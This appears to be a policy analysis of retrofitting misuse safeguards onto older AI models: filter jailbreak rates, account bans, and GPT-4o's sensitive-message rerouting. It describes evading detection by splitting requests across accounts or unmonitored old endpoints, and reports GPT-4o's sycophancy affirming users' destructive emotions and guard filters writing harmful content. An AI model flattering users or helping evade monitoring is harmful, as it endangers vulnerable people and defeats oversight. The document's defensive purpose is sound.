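On GPT-3.5, the strongest combination of filters cut the average success rate of misuse attempts from about 96% to 2.8%, well below the 28% for GPT-5.4-mini without filters. The same combination reduced GPT-5.4-mini's rate to zero, so the older model was still easier to misuse when both had filters.

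Results for individual jailbreaks make it possible to check whether the input and output filters fail independently. On Vicuna, one jailbreak succeeded on 19 of 100 goals with only the input filters and on 56 with only the output filters. If the failures were independent, it would succeed on about 11 goals with both sets in place, but it succeeded on 20. On GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives about 12, and the jailbreak succeeded on 16. For this jailbreak, the output filters mostly failed on the same goals as the input filters.

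Some of these differences are noise. The two input filters alone stopped every attempt that used another jailbreak, but after Luo and Han added the output filters, that jailbreak succeeded on three goals against each older model. Extra filters should not make an attack easier, so the likely cause is variation between runs.

The results of repeated attempts at the same goal were also correlated. With only the two output filters in place, one round of the jailbreak succeeded on about 14% of the goals tried on Vicuna, and twelve rounds succeeded on 56%. If each round had been an independent 14% chance for every goal, twelve rounds would have succeeded on about 83%. Persistence helped attackers less than that because some goals were evidently much easier than others.

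These results probably overstate how well the filters work. Luo and Han chose the jailbreaks that worked best on unprotected models and did not adapt them to the filters. Each attack was also a single message, so the tests did not cover gradual persuasion over a longer conversation. The automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 90% of a sample of answers from filtered systems, so judging errors could affect success rates as low as 2.8%.

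Public filters may also do better on public prompts than on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten such filters on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly judged 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suggests that the filters may have learned from the public prompts during training. Two of the filters sometimes wrote harmful content instead of blocking it.

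Young's results are a good reason for a developer to test its filters with unpublished prompts, even though Luo and Han did not use Qwen3Guard-8B and Anthropic's held-out test did include unfamiliar techniques.

### Tests that are still missing

Luo and Han left out the most advanced commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in early trials. Their results therefore cannot replace the missing comparison between an old model and a current flagship model protected by the same production classifiers.

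A developer could detect a large gap between the two models with a fairly small test. Suppose the newer model's success rate behind the classifiers is 0.5%. If the older model's rate is 2.5%, the worst case from the layer-by-layer test, about 600 prompts on each model would have an 80% chance of revealing the difference. Distinguishing 0.5% from 0.57% would take more than 160,000 prompts on each, but a difference that small would hardly affect the decision whether to retire the older model.

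The evidence also covers a narrow range of subjects. Anthropic's layer-by-layer test and its long red-teaming campaigns cover CBRN weapons, where relatively few ordinary users ask anything close to a prohibited question. Harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart in cybersecurity, because a professional checking a company's defences may ask for the same code as a criminal.

Google DeepMind's miss rates for cyberattacks measure only how well its probes recognised requests, not how many harmful answers would have reached users or how many more would have done so because of an older model's weaker refusals. No comparable layer-by-layer results appear to be public for cyber misuse, so the 0.57% estimate should not be applied to it.

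## Usage policies and account-level enforcement across models

A filter checks one exchange at a time, so a misuser can reword a blocked request and try again. Account-level enforcement makes repeated attempts riskier, because the developer counts them against the user who made them. A ban also applies to an account instead of a model, so in principle it should protect an old endpoint without any retraining or calibration. However, in its published rules OpenAI describes several measures as covering only certain newer models, so a blocked user might still be able to call an old one.

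### From a written policy to a ban

Enforcing a usage policy starts with a *flag*, a record that a request or an account looks suspicious. Classifiers raise many flags, but some come from other sources. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports alongside automated detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp. Such a lead is useful whichever model the scammers used.

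The developer stores each flag with the account's details and groups flags from the same account or linked accounts. An automatic rule or a human reviewer then decides whether to warn, limit or ban the user, who can usually appeal. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a combination of automated systems and human review. Anthropic's grounds for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy and opening an account from a country it doesn't serve (*Safeguards warnings and appeals*).

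Account-level enforcement depends on the model mainly at the first step, when the provider flags traffic. To cover an older model, the provider has to flag that model's traffic too and send the flags to the same records it uses for its other models. A ban must then disable the account's access to the old model as well as the new ones.

A developer can easily overlook one route to its models, as Anthropic recently did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The gap covered about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the contractors' conversations raised no flags for anyone to review.

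Anthropic could still investigate because it had the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also concluded that other gaps of this kind had become more likely. One could plausibly occur at an old endpoint running on neglected software, so a developer doing a retrofit should check the logging separately from the blocking.

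An account's history can also affect how the developer treats its next request. OpenAI said in mid-2026 that its extra checks on biology and cybersecurity requests depend partly on the account's recent activity. If the same checks ran on an old endpoint, flags from a newer model could make the old one harder to misuse. For GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI applied them only to certain models.

### Which models the published measures cover

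The table compares the main measures as OpenAI and Anthropic describe them.

| Measure | What the user loses or gains | Does it cover older models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology checks, whole organisation | Loses GPT-5 | Not according to the wording |
| OpenAI's biology checks, one end user | Loses "OpenAI model access" | Unclear |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks | Temporarily loses the models they cover | Only those rated High or Critical |
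| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Gains access to a particular model | Only if OpenAI approves that model |
| Anthropic's account bans | Loses Anthropic's products and services | Apparently, on Anthropic's own platforms |

The most ambiguous case is the block on a safety identifier, the code for one of an app's end users. As of November 23, 2026, OpenAI wrote that a high-confidence violation gets the identifier "completely blocked from OpenAI model access", but the next sentence describes an error on all future GPT-5 requests. A complete block would also stop the person from using GPT-4o through that app. If the block covers only GPT-5, the person could still use an older model if the app sent their requests there.

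Even if OpenAI now uses "GPT-5" to mean GPT-5 and every later model, the term would still exclude earlier models. However, OpenAI also warns that it may block an organisation's whole account, which would be a broader penalty.

Even a block with the widest scope depends on the app's owner attaching identifiers, which are optional. Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so the owner has to attach them separately in each one. The four APIs that OpenAI lists as accepting identifiers don't include the plain completions API, which served some of the company's oldest models.

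OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra safeguards for API models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for classifying dangerous capabilities. An organisation whose traffic looks suspicious temporarily loses access to those models. If the organisation sends identifiers for its users, OpenAI may instead block only the user responsible, after warnings and a human review.

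There is a good argument for this approach, since a model that can't write a working attack needs less protection. But it excludes most legacy endpoints, even those with weak refusals. To cover them, a developer would have to change the rule so that a suspension on a capable model also applied to older ones.

Trusted Access instead gives approved security professionals more access than ordinary customers get. Each approval applies to a specific person or service, organisation, project, model and product, so someone approved for one model isn't automatically approved for another. OpenAI would have to add an old model to the scheme to restrict its endpoint to vetted users, but it could presumably reuse the identity checks it had already done.

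Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to verify their identity to reach "certain capabilities", or as part of a routine integrity check, by presenting a physical government ID and sometimes taking a live selfie. A business also has to provide its registration number. The procedure is not tied to named models or to a model's age, so Anthropic could require it for an old endpoint. It would also strengthen bans, because a banned person would need somebody else's documents to return.

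### What the enforcement reports show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Anthropic reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025).

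These numbers are a poor measure of misuse involving weapons or cyberattacks, because they include accounts banned for breaking Anthropic's terms or regional rules, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason or by model. The jump in 2026 could reflect more users, more fake accounts or better detection. It is therefore impossible to tell whether someone misusing an old Claude model is more or less likely to lose their account than someone misusing a new one.

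Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. It received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of those appealed, compared with 4.2% in late 2024. The reversals were only 0.4% of all bans in the period, but most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent.

OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One network can include many accounts, so this total isn't comparable with another company's total of accounts.

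Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve who used Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The biology classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, then moved to Claude Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4. Anthropic describes both models as weaker and less safeguarded.

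This case is the closest thing to field evidence for the weakest-endpoint argument, but the evidence is mixed. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the less protected models over several weeks before enforcement caught it. Deprecating Sonnet 4 didn't end the work, because another lightly guarded model was available. However, Anthropic estimates that Claude provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have given. Anthropic also does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

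Anthropic's report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and almost none of the misuse in it involved the company's newest and most heavily guarded models, Fable and Mythos. Fable 5 only came out in June, so this is limited evidence that the safeguards work.

Some misusers prefer the newest model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company MiniMax of using Claude's answers, without permission, to train its own models. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Misusers who want the best answers available are not attracted to an old endpoint unless the newer model refuses their requests.

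Other cases show why a record of the whole account matters. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. A Russian procurement manager asked for mundane price quotes and tender documents to obtain goods for military customers. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time might reasonably allow any of these requests. An investigator could connect the requests in each case only if the logs from every endpoint were in one place.

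### How a gap in monitoring changes the odds

A simple model shows how much one unmonitored endpoint can matter. Suppose a harmful task takes 50 requests and the developer has a 5% chance of detecting each one. If detections are independent, the chance of finishing without a flag is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 8\%$$

If the misuser sends half of the requests to an old endpoint that raises no flags, only 25 can be flagged, and the chance of finishing with no flags rises to $0.95^{25}$, or about 28%. Developers often wait for repeated violations before they act, so the table also gives the chance of finishing with fewer than three flags.

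| Requests the developer monitors | Requests it doesn't | No flags | Fewer than three flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 8% | 54% |
| 25 | 25 | 28% | 87% |
| 10 | 40 | 60% | 99% |
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

A misuser who understood this would use the newer endpoint only for requests that need a capable model and send everything else to the old one.

The independence assumption makes detection look more likely than it probably is. The requests in one task tend to share a subject and a disguise, so a classifier that misses the first may well miss the rest. Suppose half of misusers disguise their requests well and face a 1% chance of detection each time, while the other half face 9%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen misuser finishes 50 requests without a flag is

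$$\tfrac12(0.99^{50}) + \tfrac12(0.91^{50}) \approx 31\%$$

Nearly all of those who finish are the skilled ones. A flag can also come too late, for example on the 49th request.

Banning accounts after a fixed number of flags can affect busy innocent customers more often than misusers. At a false flag rate of 0.05%, an account that sends 10,000 harmless requests can expect five flags, while the misuser in the example can expect only 2.5. If the developer banned every account with three or more flags, it would ban the innocent account about 88% of the time and the misuser about 46% of the time.

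Comparing flags per request would easily separate those two accounts, since the misuser's rate is 5%. But a misuser can hide by adding harmless requests. An account with 50 harmful requests among 10,000 would average about 7.5 flags, not far above the innocent account's five, so a developer would have to read the flagged requests to tell the two accounts apart.

This problem could be worse on an old endpoint. At the 0.5% false refusal rate of the biology homework apps in the earlier example, 10,000 requests would produce 50 flags. Banning an app's owner on that basis would cut off every student who uses the app, possibly on every model. Identifiers let the developer see whether the 50 flags came from 50 different students or mostly from one.

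Users sometimes receive mistaken warnings and may not learn the reason. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a programmer describes receiving a cyber-abuse warning during what they considered ordinary software work. The reply to their appeal did not identify the request or the rule involved. The post gives only the programmer's account, but features such as logins, backups and data exports could plausibly resemble an attack. OpenAI tells customers that an extra safety check does not in itself mean it has found a violation.

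### Counting a ban as lost time

Bans are better judged by how much they slow misuse, because they rarely make it impossible. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) includes this slowdown in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The paper's hypothetical developer combines refusal training and classifiers with identity checks, and it suspends, warns and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests. It may also report the worst cases to the authorities.

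The developer pays a red team to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. When the developer would have banned a red-teamer, it tells them so and adds a penalty to their recorded time, because real bans would waste their time and make the results erratic. A second red team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

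Next, the developer estimates how much harm the remaining misusers would do. The expected harm is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts, $D$ is the damage from each success, $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt lasting time $t$ succeeds, and $f_T$ describes how long misusers are willing to keep trying. Safeguards change $p(t)$ by delaying the misuser:

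$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests answered and $Q$ is the number a misuser would make per day without safeguards, so $r/Q$ is the time the work itself takes. $E(r)$ is the extra time spent on jailbreaks and bans. Misusers have the same chance of success as before, but reach it $E(r)$ days later, and some will have given up by then. The developer subtracts the harm expected if the AI were not available, since some people would succeed without it.

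The following example uses invented numbers. A misuser needs 50 answers and makes two requests a day, so the work takes 25 days. Without AI, it would take 90. Each ban delays the work by three days, and the share of misusers willing to continue for $t$ days is $e^{-t/30}$.

| How the misuser works | Work | Jailbreaks | Bans | Total | Share who persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 90 days | – | – | 90 days | 5% |
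| Newer model | 25 days | 20 days | 8, costing 24 days | 69 days | 10% |
| Older model, covered by bans | 25 days | 5 days | 4, costing 12 days | 42 days | 25% |
| Older model, not covered | 25 days | 5 days | None | 30 days | 37% |

Extending bans to the older model helps a good deal, but misusers still finish much sooner than on the newer one. The older model's jailbreaks are easier, which saves time and leads to fewer failed attempts and so fewer bans. The developer could make up the difference by making each ban harder to evade. If identity checks increased the delay from each ban from three days to ten, misuse on the older model would take 70 days in total, about the same as it now takes on the newer model.

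The older model's lower ability could have the same effect. If its poorer answers lengthened the work from 25 days to 60, the total would be 77 days with ordinary bans, and only 8% of misusers would persist. In an extreme case, if the older model saved no time even without safeguards, the developer could argue that it adds no risk through this route. The developer would have to measure this effect for each old model.

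Clymer and colleagues analyse one AI assistant at a time. A misuser with access to several can choose the easiest one for each request, so separate tests of the old and new models could both look reassuring but miss the danger of using them together. The red team in their safety case may use any resources available to a real misuser, including other AI models. For a retrofit, those resources should include every endpoint the developer still offers, with accounts and the running total of bans shared across all of them.

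The safety case also depends on the developer's promise to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In the paper's simulation, a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards takes about three months to push the risk over the limit, so a month is fast enough. The developer retrains both the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. On an old snapshot with fixed weights, the developer could update only the classifiers. If that didn't work, it would have to restrict access, which might mean retiring the model early.

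Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the paper's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values. The most important assumption for bans is that causing serious harm takes at least two weeks. If a misuser needed only three answers, and each had a 5% chance of being flagged, they would have an 86% chance of getting all three without a flag, and a ban afterwards would achieve little. For harms like that, the developer has to rely on the filters and the model's refusals.

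### New accounts, resellers and customers who keep their data private

Banning an account does little to stop a user who already has another. Anthropic attributes 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts operated for three Chinese AI companies, an average of fewer than 700 per account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

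A misuser can evade a per-account flag count by spreading requests across accounts. If the misuser in the detection model divides 50 monitored requests equally among ten accounts, the chance that any account reaches three flags is about 1%, compared with 46% if one account sends them all. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts are connected. In the campaign it attributes to DeepSeek, the accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. These signs are just as useful on an old model, because they come from the account and its traffic.

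Identifiers have a similar weakness. OpenAI suggests that apps create them from an email address or username, or from a session ID for people who haven't logged in, so a blocked student could return with a new email address, or perhaps just by starting a new session. OpenAI expects the app's owner to prevent this.

Resellers hide the user more thoroughly. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a single account was relaying traffic for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Banning the account cuts off all of them, but they can find another relay. Legitimate intermediaries can help developers tell users apart. The software company Vercel, for example, lets its customers send the model's developer a code for each end user, according to its *Safety identifiers*.

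Another case combined several of these methods. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days and later used subscriptions under new identities. The platform also began using other companies' models for biology questions that Claude would refuse, and its developer added a test that failed if one of those questions reached Claude.

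A ban by one company can't stop people from using another company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI sometimes use different models at different stages of their work. Each developer may then have only part of the evidence, which is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic share information about the networks they find.

The chikungunya platform also used a service with zero data retention, which leaves investigators no conversations to reread. OpenAI partly compensates for this by using its cybersecurity checks to block suspicious requests immediately for customers with zero data retention, and it can still limit their access if the suspicious activity continues. A developer could presumably count flags without storing the conversations and act on a pattern, but a reviewer would have little evidence for checking whether the flags were right.

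When someone misuses a stolen key, the flags count against its owner. Anthropic describes an attacker who used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Keys to old endpoints may be especially exposed if they are in software that nobody maintains. Suspending the key would stop the thief but break the owner's software until somebody replaced the key.

Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that classifiers aren't enough where the same research can serve good or bad ends. It also wants evidence about users and their institutions, and enough stored data to identify misuse. Both reduce ordinary customers' privacy. Persona, which checks identities for Anthropic, holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when it reviews an appeal. OpenAI's scrambled identifiers protect the user's name but make it harder to recognise the same person in two apps.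 A retrofit that added ID checks or longer data storage would change the terms for customers who may have stayed on the old model to avoid changes, and some might prefer to migrate.

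## GPT-4o and the rerouting of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o in ChatGPT is the closest documented case of a developer building a safeguard around one older model. For about four and a half months, OpenAI had a newer model answer some messages from people who had selected GPT-4o. The company designed this mainly for people in distress rather than misusers, so the case is more useful for understanding rerouting than for judging how well a retrofitted safeguard stops weapons advice.

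### Withdrawal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was known for its warm and agreeable style. In spring 2025, an update made it so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI rolled that update back. When it launched GPT-5 in August, it announced that it was shutting GPT-4o down, and users protested. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman promised to let paying ChatGPT customers keep using the model and to track how many did before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

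OpenAI began rerouting sensitive messages that September. On January 29, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more warmth and control over tone, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people. If OpenAI counted free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the percentage understates the model's popularity among users who could.

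The retirement of GPT-4o is not evidence that rerouting had failed. OpenAI's announcement gave no safety reason, and the company removed GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day. Other people have suggested different reasons. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to suicides, and the retirement could be read as a response. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a critic who saw the campaign to save the model as a symptom of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

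Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT, until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On the API, OpenAI closed the chatgpt-4o-latest endpoint in February. The last two dated snapshots of GPT-4o still worked on November 18, 2026, ahead of their January 2027 shutdown. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement.

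Some of GPT-4o's admirers used the API to build their own versions of the model at home. OpenAI describes the router only as part of ChatGPT, so a person who moved to the API may have kept using GPT-4o without the safeguard.

### How the router handled each message

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI argued that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently. It was testing the system by late September, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the trigger more broadly as "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

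Suppose a user selects GPT-4o and asks for help with a poem. The router detects nothing sensitive, so GPT-4o answers. The user then writes that they can't see any reason to go on. The router sends this message to the newer model, which can respond to the distress and suggest a crisis line. When the user returns to the poem, GPT-4o answers again, because the system routes each message separately.

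Presumably the newer model is given the earlier conversation, and GPT-4o is given the newer model's answer when it takes over again. That answer might make GPT-4o's later replies more careful, or GPT-4o might go back to responding as it did before. OpenAI has published no test of this handover.

On October 3, OpenAI changed its router to send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant when a user had selected a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. OpenAI had retrained this faster model, and according to the company's *Model Release Notes*, it now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on such messages.

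OpenAI had improved the answers that GPT-4o users got at sensitive moments without changing GPT-4o. Rerouting also lets a developer apply new rules without changing the older model. Later that month, OpenAI extended its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, to cover delusions, mania and users' ties to other people. A newer model that followed this guidance could then answer the messages where it mattered most.

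OpenAI has not published the rules the router uses to detect sensitive messages. The best outside evidence is a technical review by a user called Lex, which The Decoder describes. Lex found that the router often sent harmless emotional or personal prompts, as well as questions about the model's own persona or awareness, to what appeared to be a variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety". Users also identified a second destination, apparently for requests that might be illegal. If they were right, OpenAI was also rerouting some possible misuse, but it does not seem to have confirmed this.

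### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports two main kinds of test. In one, psychiatrists and psychologists compared answers from the October version of GPT-5 with those from GPT-4o and other earlier models. In the other, an automatic grader checked whether the August and October versions of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

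| Subject | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | Sample | August GPT-5, compliant | October GPT-5, compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% fewer | 677 | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer | 630 | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% fewer | 507 | 50% | 97% |

These results measure the replacement model, not the router. The clinicians' comparison is more relevant because it includes GPT-4o, though the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. The automatic scores compare two versions of GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't reflect performance in ordinary conversations.

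GPT-5 Instant was newer than GPT-4o, but in the August scores, before its retraining, it met OpenAI's guidelines in only 27% of the difficult mental health conversations. Because a newer model may be no better, a developer planning to reroute conversations needs to test the model that will receive them on the harm in question.

OpenAI also estimated that undesired answers in real traffic fell by 65% for both mental health and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. The baseline is again the August version of GPT-5. For self-harm, OpenAI credits both the improved model and additional safeguards. Rerouting may be one of those safeguards, but the company gives no separate figure for its effect.

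To estimate what rerouting itself achieved, one would need to know how many sensitive messages the router caught. Let $d$ be that share, and $r$ the reduction in undesired answers when the newer model replies instead of GPT-4o. If the router catches easy and hard cases equally well, undesired answers fall by

$$d \times r$$

Undesired answers in these difficult conversations would fall by about 36% if $r = 52\%$, the clinicians' figure for self-harm, and $d = 70\%$, a number invented for illustration. Even a perfect router ($d = 100\%$) would leave 48% of them. OpenAI has published estimates of $r$ but not of $d$.

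The router's false alarm rate is also unknown, but false alarms were probably common. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment. Together these make up at most 0.09% of messages, or 900 in a million. A router that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would redirect 810 sensitive messages and about 5,000 harmless ones. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, more than half of the redirected messages would be harmless. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

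### Harms that build up over a conversation

Someone misusing a model usually wants something specific, such as a missing step in a weapons recipe, which a single answer may supply. GPT-4o became controversial for harms that develop differently, including flattery (which AI researchers call *sycophancy*), the reinforcement of delusions, and dependence on the chatbot. In these cases, the user isn't trying to get past any safeguard and may be the person harmed.

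For example, someone might mention that they keep noticing the same car outside their house, and the model calls them observant. Over the next few weeks, it calls each new coincidence interesting and praises the person for seeing what others miss. Each answer could be harmless in another conversation, but together they may help turn a worry into a fixed belief.

A filter that checks each answer separately can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. If each of 200 answers scores 0.2 on a classifier with a threshold of 0.6, the highest score and the running average both stay at 0.2. Adding up the scores would eventually trigger the filter, but it would also flag any long, friendly conversation. The classifier can instead read the whole conversation, as Anthropic's input classifier does, but the developer then has to define and label a harmful pattern, which is harder than labelling a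 dangerous recipe.

Blocking is also a poor response to distress. OpenAI gives the example of a user who believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. An error message would leave this person frightened and alone. The updated model acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can steal thoughts, offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. Rerouting can give a GPT-4o user an answer like this.

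Rerouting one message at a time may still miss much of the harm. If the newer model writes the five most sensitive answers in a conversation and GPT-4o writes the other 95, GPT-4o still sets the tone. The router might detect a message in which a user says the chatbot is their only friend, but miss the months of agreeable conversation that led to it.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes *safety summaries*, short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. A request that looks ordinary on its own may look different if the same person talked about hurting someone the week before.

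In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the share of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In long single conversations, it improved by 16% for harm to others and by 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests occasional mistakes. OpenAI found no meaningful preference among users for ordinary answers written without the summaries.

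This work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it doesn't directly address flattery or dependence. It would also be difficult to copy on an old endpoint because, although a separate model writes the summaries, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use them, and an old snapshot hasn't had that training. The developer could instead give the summary to the router, which would then send more of that user's messages to a newer model. On the API, even this would require a way to recognise the same end user in different conversations, and customers don't have to provide one.

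OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. These could help with people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, which would make the methods more relevant to retrofitting older models.

### Objections to hidden switching

Many GPT-4o users had chosen the model for its personality, so they objected when another model answered. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber complained that they were paying for GPT-4o but couldn't keep a conversation on it, and asked for a way to opt out. A follow-up described how a question about politics inside an imaginary company also triggered the switch.

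The subscriber also claimed that ChatGPT stayed on the restricted model whatever they typed next. That conflicts with Turley's account of a temporary switch. It may have been a fault, as the subscriber suspected, or the detector may have kept reacting to earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic warns that users of its own system who switch back to the original model may trigger the safeguards again if the flagged request is still in the conversation.

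Critics complained that OpenAI did not tell users when it switched models, which The Decoder reports some found patronising. They also felt that OpenAI was failing to distinguish clearly between protecting children and restricting everybody. They did not quote any rule that OpenAI had broken.

Turley replied that the company already routed some conversations to reasoning models when they needed more thought, and that it wanted every answer to follow the Model Spec. OpenAI had also announced the plan at the start of September. Turley added that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked. This is only a partial answer, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking. Labelling each rerouted answer would have removed the need to ask.

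An opt-out is harder to justify, because people who are deeply attached to GPT-4o, or whose delusions it has encouraged, may be especially likely to turn the router off. But a router with many false alarms also overrides many adults who are in no danger, and OpenAI's published reply does not address their request for a choice.

GPT-4o's retirement also drew complaints about consent. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises about the model's future and failing to give "plenty of notice". ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice, while OpenAI normally promises API customers six months. In May 2026, the company gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5.

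Losing the model could also hurt some of the people the router was supposed to protect. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend, although she expected healthy users to cope. A developer can't assume that retiring a model is the safe choice for users who depend on it.

### Sending flagged requests to an older model

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both documented the reverse arrangement, in which an older or less capable model answers requests flagged on a newer one. As with the fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the aim is to limit how much a capable model could help with an attack, rather than to find a better-behaved model.

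| Model the user selected | Flagged subject | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Biology and chemistry | Claude Opus 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology, or developing frontier language models | Claude Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High-risk cybersecurity | GPT-5.2 |

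The last row comes from OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which describes automated monitors that look for suspicious activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead lets the user choose whether to retry on a less capable model.

Anthropic's system is far more visible than OpenAI's router was in 2025. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user gets a notice and that a label on the answer identifies the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or manually send it to a less capable model. Users can therefore refuse the substitute model without bypassing the safeguard. OpenAI could have offered GPT-4o users a similar option for less urgent messages.

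The switch also lasts longer, because Anthropic leaves the conversation on the older model until the user selects the newer one again. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, their software receives a response that marks the request as stopped.

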